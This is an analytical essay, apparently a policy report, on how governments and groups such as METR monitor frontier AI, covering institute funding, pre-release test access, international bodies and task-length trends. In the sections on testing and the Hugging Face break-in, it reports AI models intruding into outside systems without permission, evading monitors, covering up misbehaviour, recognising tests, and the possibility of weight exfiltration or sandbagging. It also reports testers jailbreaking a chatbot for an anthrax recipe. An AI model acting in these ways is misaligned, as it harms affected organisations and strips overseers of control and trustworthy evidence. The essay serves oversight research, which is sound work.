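Britain's national AI testing body has far more money than its American counterpart, although most of the leading developers are American. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million (about $88 million) a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million in October 2026. The American centre, CAISI, received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI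 the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute's annual funding is therefore nearly nine times CAISI's regular budget, or about six times its budget with the loan.

A bill in Congress from Representative Jay Obernolte may narrow the gap by giving the centre a legal basis and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously, though Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

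### A dozen watchers or a hundred testers

The British institute alone has more than eight times as many technical staff as the dozen people Robin Hanson thought could be enough for monitoring. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore.

Hanson's watchers would have had an easier job, mostly reading statistics and consulting experts. The British staff try to find out how a particular model could help someone cause harm, and they have to start again with each new model. The New York Times describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's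 newest chatbot. In another test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

This work needs specialists, since someone has to judge whether a recipe for anthrax would work. It also needs a great deal of computing power, and the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Wages are probably a fairly small part of the cost. Staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, so 100 specialists on that salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget.

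The pay limit is still a problem because AI companies offer some of the same people millions. Many staff took large pay cuts to join for what some of them call a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress how hard it was to recruit testers for the American centre. Short-term staff can bring recent knowledge of how the companies work, but an institute that depends on them has to keep replacing its most experienced testers.

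A dozen people could still do the job Hanson described, but today they would want the test results that a much larger group produces.

### What governments were supposed to measure

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark proposed a much broader programme than testing for dangerous abilities. They wanted governments to check AI products already in use for bias and unreliability, and to follow AI research through its publications, its results on standard tests, and the computing power, data and money going into it. Governments would also judge how close the technology was to practical use in areas that mattered to them, such as medicine or defence. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harms, a survey of AI spending in each industry, or a competition to find weaknesses in common image-recognition systems.

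Governments have since made most progress on monitoring dangerous abilities. The British institute's trends report found that models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. Officials can use that rate to plan for next year's models.

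Work on AI's everyday effects is less advanced. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, less than a sixth of the institute's regular budget. Universities and non-profits still do much of the tracking of AI research. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to rank AI products by fairness or energy use, like the Energy Star labels on American appliances, but the idea does not appear to have caught on.

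They expected government offices to last longer than projects at think tanks or companies. The American centre's recent history and the 2025 shutdown of FEWS NET, the famine early-warning network, make this look optimistic.

They were more accurate in predicting that, without good measurement, new AI products would surprise policymakers, who would then make hurried and poorly informed rules. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Cabinet members, business leaders and a former presidential adviser competed to shape the outcome. More measurement might not have helped, because the government already had testers and largely ignored them.

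### What a count of news reports can show

The OECD's monitor is the closest international equivalent to a national record of harms. Its total of incidents and hazards rose by about 70% between 2024 and 2025. Even if news coverage had stayed the same, this rise would not show that AI had become more dangerous to use, because use may have grown faster. If use had doubled, for example, reports per use would have fallen by about 15%.

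The total also doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. A scam that cost one family its savings and an AI agent's break-in at a large company could each add one to the count. Countries with few technology reporters are probably under-represented.

Journalists mostly learn about harms that have victims, witnesses or court records. They will hear of a deepfake that humiliates a politician, but a model that tries to escape its developer's controls may leave evidence only on the developer's computers. Gomez and colleagues found the same difficulty with official reports. The OECD's figures can therefore help officials notice a new kind of fraud or see which industries are having trouble, but they are a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. A year with few news reports would not show that the risk is low.

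Compulsory reports would improve the count, provided that countries used the same definitions. If one country counts every deepfake and another counts only those that lead to a prosecution, their combined total is of little use.

### Access depends on Washington

The British institute gets its best evidence from testing models before companies release them. Early testing gives developers time to fix problems, but they can refuse to cooperate.

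The arrangement worked well at first. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to the British institute, the only government body outside the United States to receive it. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

In September the institute lost much of this access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from foreign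 partners until American officials had tested them. An American official told Politico that the policy covered every new frontier model. If so, officials applied it unevenly, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for it, confirmed it the same day. He gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles. When asked whether the change would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

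The institute had the same staff, computers and budget during the block as before, so more money would not have solved the problem. A British law requiring access would help if a company were reluctant. It would do less against an American ban, since Parliament cannot order a company in California to break American rules. At most, Parliament could keep the model off the British market, which would hurt British customers and might put little pressure on the White House.

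Even when the AI Security Institute receives a model, it may learn little about how the developer made it. The institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their approaches to development, but The New York Times reports that companies do not tell its researchers how they train and create their top models. These accounts may both be true, since the institute could know a company's general methods without knowing what went into a particular model. The missing information matters most if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

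### Inside government or outside

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central monitoring work themselves, with outside researchers able to help. Officials would then measure what policymakers needed to know, and the government would gain staff who understood the technology. Those staff could advise other departments and reuse the same tools when a new question came up.

The British institute has worked much as hoped. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director until this year came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A non-profit would struggle to get this close to the people who make decisions or handle secret intelligence.

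The American centre is inside government too, and that has made it easy to silence. The White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In November, the Associated Press wrote in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

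Both could be right, since a body that moves closer to power is more likely to be heard but also easier to control. A law setting out the centre's duties would give it some protection. Some members of Congress have also discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. One possible home is the Department of Energy, which has experience of national security work and an agreement with AI companies over supercomputers.

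METR, which worked with Karnofsky on the first if-then commitments, does not answer to a minister who can tell it to stop publishing. But it has no right to enter a company, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions can decline to work with it again. Its donors can also stop funding it.

Industry could pay instead. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* contrasts two proposals that company leaders published in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the American aviation regulator, with compulsory outside testing and a legal power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. An industry body could pay specialists far more than a government can, and it would not have to wait for Congress to approve its budget.

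If AI companies fund monitoring, they are paying for their own inspection, which could compromise its independence. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did not build monitoring systems, companies would fund ones that suited their commercial interests. A compulsory fee would reduce the problem, because a company could not stop paying after a bad report. The rules would also have to keep companies from choosing the testers or deciding what the testers may publish.

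### Public findings and private warnings

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. A detailed account of how testers got a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot would show other people how to get one. The New York Times withheld even the chatbot's name, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Companies may also show more to testers who keep company secrets.

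A private report helps only its recipients, and nobody else can check it. Agreements between institutes let somewhat more people see the findings. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes an agreement to share findings, do joint research and exchange staff. An international network also connects the British institute to others. A country outside these arrangements, such as Peru, would still have to wait for whatever the members chose to release.

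Testers can often publish the result and keep the method private. The British institute has reported that its staff needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours for a later one. The public can learn from this that safeguards have improved without learning how to defeat them. A blanket halt to publication, as in the United States, is much harder to justify, and members of Congress were asking about it by August.

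Who decides when to tell the public about a danger also matters. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the letter also warned that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The warning was close to the announcement Hanson wanted his watchers to make when the time came.

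The public could read the letter because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. A prime minister who found the warning awkward could probably have kept it private, since the institute is part of a ministry and no law requires it to speak publicly. The EU has a more formal arrangement. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

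### One world body or several

In the spring of 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN secretary-general supported the idea, and others proposed bodies like those for climate science and aviation. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, because AI posed too many different problems and involved too many different actors. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also doubts that one agency could handle such a range of issues, and would rather update the UN's existing institutions.

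With a single monitoring body, companies would deal with one set of testers, and governments could not pick whichever report suited them. But that body's failure could disrupt monitoring everywhere at once. When FEWS NET went offline, the other international hunger monitor kept working. If a single world institute had done all AI testing in September 2026, one government might have been able to cut off everyone's access.

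Scientific reports on AI risk are mainly meant to give governments a shared account of the facts. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on a meeting of experts held by the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford, and concluded that no single process could do everything governments wanted from such a report. Many countries care more about getting the benefits of AI than about extreme risks, so a report that covers only the risks may not interest them. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to argue about. Scientists prefer peer-reviewed research, but much of the latest evidence belongs to companies and has not been peer reviewed.

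The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows the benefits and drawbacks of involving governments. Scientists write its reports, but representatives of 195 countries approve the summary line by line. Governments find it difficult to disown a text they have approved, which makes it a good basis for policy. However, the process usually takes five to seven years, and critics say the search for agreement has made some forecasts too optimistic. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, would have come out between 2025 and 2027.

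Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the writing. Independent scientists would produce the other every year and look only at the risks of the most advanced systems. The two groups could share advisers and hold joint events, but a closer connection might slow the scientists down or make the UN process less inclusive.

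The second report would continue the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of work that Britain started at its 2023 summit. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part in the first version, and Britain wrote the rules. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full control over the text. This made it possible to finish an interim report within about six months, but governments that had little say in the process could more easily dismiss the result. Ireland's representative objected in print that its tone was excessively negative. The writers also could not use secret or company-owned data, so they may have missed things that testers at the British institute already knew.

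Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the report. The network of national institutes was the natural successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work before, but its membership is limited. The International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, was less political but had less reliable funding.

The UN chose a different design from the one Pouget and colleagues had recommended. Its panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year, much faster than the IPCC. It resembles the scientist-led UN process they had warned against, because they feared such a process would report less about serious risks and still lack the authority that comes from governments' approval. The International AI Safety Report has continued, so there are now two expert assessments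 of AI. Governments discuss the findings in a separate UN dialogue, and politicians can still endorse both assessments in general terms without accepting any particular statement in them.

### Keeping the scientists away from the penalties

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies might do and groups them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish where scientists agree about AI's risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them, and perhaps check whether they complied. A third institution would spread access to useful AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research.

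Ho and colleagues expected the commission to struggle with politics and a lack of good research, while the governance body would have to persuade countries to join and keep its standards up to date. If one organisation did both jobs, every scientific finding could lead to a restriction, so governments would have a strong reason to dispute the science. Karnofsky felt similar pressure when he applied Anthropic's thresholds.

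In 2023 several organisations, including the OECD, were trying to build agreement about AI's risks, and others were writing technical standards. Ho and colleagues named no international body that checked compliance.

Separation also has a disadvantage, because decision-makers may ignore scientists who have no connection to anyone with power. The American centre had this problem even though it was in the department that imposed the export controls.

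Two British parliamentary committees disagree about how to divide responsibility for overseeing AI. One wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute to provide the evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body to monitor harms, write codes of practice and impose penalties, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. A single body would be simpler for the public to deal with, but the three-way division seems better for testing, because companies may be more open with testers who cannot fine them, and the testers would have less reason to soften a result.

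The UK government said in January 2025 that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), but the institute still relies on voluntary cooperation. The October 2026 budget gave some of the emergency work to a separate body. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go out of control. Burnham has also asked the institute to draft international safety standards for the G20 group of major economies. The institute has the expertise to do this, but it could soon be testing companies against standards it helped to write.

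### A standards body that inspects governments

Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, has proposed a way to enforce standards without international inspectors. In an early version, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested that an international body certify countries whose AI rules met a minimum standard. Other countries could then refuse to export specialised chips and other supplies to countries without certification.

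Trager (2026) developed the idea in *Foreign Affairs* this December, using the Financial Action Task Force as his main example. The G7 countries created the task force in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It sets rules against money laundering and judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, but it does not inspect banks. Countries that fail go on a grey list or a black list, and members must apply extra checks to transactions involving blacklisted countries. Banks can be fined billions for a mistake, so many stop doing business in those countries. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

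An AI body would work in much the same way. Its members might agree to require outside safety tests, forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would check each country's laws against these standards. It could also collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and arrange for developers to share information directly. Members could refuse to trade AI products or supplies with countries that did not meet the standards. Trager points out that the Netherlands makes essential machines for producing advanced chips, while Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply other important parts and materials. He thinks governments could set up the body within months.

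Trager's proposal avoids one of the main obstacles to a treaty. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. It also sees no incentive for the United States to restrict its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home. Under the proposal, no foreign inspector would enter a Chinese or American laboratory, and each government would enforce the standards itself.

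A law is much easier to check than a company's behaviour. A country could pass good rules and then quietly exempt a developer it favours. Data on computing power might reveal a large undeclared training run, but it would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Finding that out would still depend on national institutes and the access they could get.

The threat of a blacklist would probably work best against smaller countries that hoped to attract AI companies with weak rules. It would be far harder to use against the United States, because the countries that would have to impose it depend on American chips and models. In September Britain could not get some new American models for testing. Trager expects the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did, but those partners would first have to be willing to risk a trade dispute.

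## Whether a warning would come in time

Even a monitoring body with good staff, secure funding and ministers who listen is no use if the danger arrives faster than anyone can respond. Hanson expects AI to advance in steps small enough to give warning. Scher and colleagues fear that the decisive step will come too fast, or inside a company where nobody else can see it. By late 2026, researchers had collected enough evidence to partly test these expectations.

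### How long a task a model can finish

Probably the best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. The researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. An AI model then tries each task six times. The researchers fit a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* hours, which can be written as

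*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, used only as a measure of difficulty. Models usually finish several times faster. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore be reliable at one particular dangerous task well before its average looked alarming.

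*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's latest figures. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The long record partly supports Hanson. When METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and early 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. People who followed that trend had years to see that models were improving.

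### Why the measuring gets harder

A useful test has to include tasks that the best models fail, and such tasks now take people days. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. The researchers had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. A month later METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

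Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Money is no longer the main obstacle, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the work takes time, and if the longest tasks in a new set are four times as long as the current horizon, models will catch up with them in about seven months.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the current rate, models take about a year to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. Adding tasks later narrowed the range, but a single estimate would have been little help to an official who had to decide whether a threshold was three or fifteen months away.

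Some abilities cannot be measured this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no such supply of problems for teaching it to decide which research is worth doing.

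### One year of negotiation

Suppose governments begin negotiating a halt when the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours, equivalent to three or four days of a person's work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the talks take a year, it will grow about tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of work. If the talks take 435 days, as long as Congress needed for its human-trafficking measure, the horizon will grow almost sixteenfold.

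The same arithmetic shows how much notice there would be before a known danger point. If models became dangerous at 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, they would be about 2.6 doublings away, which is a little over nine months at the present rate. With a doubling time of seven months, the notice would be 18 months. A smooth curve gives some notice, as Hanson expected, but at the present rate it is less than a new treaty would probably need. Nine months would be ample if governments had already agreed on the halt and needed only two months to carry it out.

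In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such projections are badly misleading because real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's measurements of its own coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these figures, the horizon for OpenAI's everyday research is around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's best reading. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

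Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a higher share of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. At that pace it would grow at least threefold during a year of talks, which is much less than tenfold but still enough to make a limit drafted in the first month look out of date by the last.

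Which figure matters depends on the danger. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, so progress on checkable tasks is a fair guide to how fast cyberattacks will improve. Research that leads to a new kind of AI also needs judgement about what to try next, so the slower figures should be given more weight there.

### A faster pace inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

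Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. They attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though they are very unsure of that number. Staff told them that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes important advances on its own.

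A government that looked at the trend in October 2025 might have concluded that it had 24 months before a certain ability arrived. At 1.9 times the old rate, it would have had less than 13 months, and METR's wider range gives anything from 8 to about 18. The faster rate would have cut the government's warning time by about half without any sudden jump in ability.

This partly supports both sides. Hanson's doubt that progress would come in large jumps holds up fairly well, because faster progress is still a series of steps that monitors can follow. But the most likely cause of the speed-up is AI that helps build better AI, as Yudkowsky feared, and METR's researchers saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. They were not confident, since their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

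The speed-up may be smaller than it looks, because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### The forecasters' record

Hanson's argument also depends on people knowing roughly how far off powerful AI is, and forecasters have done rather badly at predicting that. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters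 predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that figure by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, would be 32% at the end of the year. It had reached 94% by September.

Specialists also underestimated the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

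Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters who have just been too cautious may overcorrect. But planners have to choose some margin for error, and the recent errors were mostly in the same direction. If experts expect an ability in two years, it would be sensible to have the response ready in one. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that until about a decade ago, people could list basic things that AI could not do and rely on the list for years. They no longer can, so next year's models may pose a danger that today's do not.

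### Models that only the developer has seen

People outside the companies measure progress mainly through public models, while developers work with newer ones. METR's researchers had data on three unreleased Anthropic models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

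Anthropic had mentioned Model 2 in its August risk report, but at least three months passed between the end of its training and METR's assessment of 5 November. If internal models improve at the same pace as METR's public series, the horizon can grow by nearly 80% in three months. An outside tester then needs at least a week or two with a model to measure it. These delays don't matter much for a danger that depends on millions of people using the model, but the danger from theft, loss of control or AI that accelerates research may begin on the day the developer's staff start using it.

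The scores of Anthropic's internal models also make it much harder to argue that the company made one unusual jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published to 1.9.

Developers also use their models on a scale that outsiders rarely match. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. An evaluator who spends a few hundred dollars on a test could miss what the same model can do for someone who spends a hundred times as much.

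METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic changed around October 2025, and outsiders with internal data confirmed the change 13 months later. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can distinguish a change in trend from noise without several more data points. Anthropic had also published its own estimates before the outside confirmation. Still, a year is a long time to take to detect a change that leaves half as much time as expected.

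Annual reports are too slow for this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) made this point in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they issued an early update to the International AI Safety Report. Over the eight months to August 2025, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

### Checking the company's own account

In May METR (2026), which reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports, said that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself. In August Anthropic again reported that it had not reached its own threshold of two years of progress in one year, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic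 on the cusp of RSI?* In November METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. Within days Anthropic declared the threshold met, six months after METR had criticized the evidence in the February report.

In October, METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. METR's best guess was that this was correct as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

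If an AI system is safe because its safeguards are good, it will probably still be safe next year. Safety that depends on the system's limited ability is less reassuring, and someone should ask how fast that ability is growing. The length of checkable tasks that AI systems can complete is growing tenfold a year, so an assurance based on limited ability could expire before the next annual report.

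Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Some lapses were public, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one from the August report, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

Anthropic redacted far more from the November assessment. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could say it had relied on redacted material but could not reveal it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown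 Calls* (2026).

McCandlish's reason is serious, and it will apply to any warning about AI systems that speed up AI research, because the best evidence of the danger is also useful to rivals. It need not apply to every risk. In early 2026, four companies gave METR access for a study of whether AI agents used inside the companies that develop them might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

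There is good reason to trust METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that it takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. But a trustworthy reviewer in California is not enough for coordinated intervention. The Chinese government would want to see the evidence if asked to halt its own developers, and so would an American company that suspected a rival of exaggerating. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let legislators read it without publishing it. That would help in Washington, but foreign governments still would not see the evidence.

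### The break-in at Hugging Face

Evidence about a speed-up builds over months, but people may also need to detect sudden events. In July 2026, OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, without permission. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them before they reached another company.

A failure that harms an outside organization is relatively easy to find because it leaves traces in both the developer's records and the victim's. If the developer misses them, the victim may still notice. But if a model copied its weights to another machine inside the developer's network, or quietly did poor work on a safety test, there would be no outside victim to report it. So even a quick discovery at Hugging Face would be weak evidence of how quickly anyone would detect those cases.

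The public learned of the incident fairly soon, and by August OpenAI was openly promising to revise its safety framework because of it. METR also briefly investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. On 30 September its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the case and similar problems across the industry. By then, between two and three months had passed since the break-in. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can manage grows by about half or more in that time. The delay was tolerable because the breach was already over, but it could have been far too long if the models had still been at large.

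AI companies' internal monitoring has improved but can still be evaded. In a three-week exercise that METR reported in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents. A similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring had also found several. Both companies had invited the exercises. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their logs as carefully as any other critical security system.

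Tests are getting less reliable because AI models are getting better at recognizing what is being tested. METR had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, and found in November that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake. Developers also have little incentive to report what they find, so outsiders may get neither reliable test results nor a prompt account of what happened.

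### What would change the odds

A run of accurate predictions would be the strongest evidence that a warning would come. Before a developer finished training its next model, evaluators could record the scores they expected on dangerous tasks and give them to someone outside the company. If several models in a row scored within the predicted range, and weak versions of each dangerous ability appeared a year or two before strong ones, governments could reasonably plan on having that much time. Continued failure on tasks that need judgement would also support Hanson's view, since the pace of progress would still depend on human researchers.

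A single bad surprise would strengthen the case for acting early, such as an internal model having a dangerous ability at full strength when tests had found it weak or absent in the previous model. Learning that a model had evaded its monitors for months would strengthen the case just as much. So would a further acceleration in the horizon's growth. If the horizon doubled every two months, it would grow 64-fold during a year of negotiation, and the notice before it reached 160 hours would shrink from nine months to about five.

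A run of unsurprising test results is harder to interpret than a surprising one, because it could mean either that models are improving predictably or that they have learned to recognise the tests. Evaluators would have a better chance of telling the difference if they could see training records and logs of the models' ordinary work as well as test scores, and could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

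## What governments and companies did after the warnings of 2026

Between July and early December 2026, companies and governments had several chances to act on warnings about advanced AI. AI models broke into outside companies' systems, OpenAI found that one of its models might be able to attack well-defended computers without human help, and METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Some responses came within a day, but the fastest mostly came from a single company acting for itself.

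| Date | Warning | Response | Whom it bound | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI halts some model use in research, then pauses part of its training for two weeks | OpenAI, by its own choice | First halt immediate |
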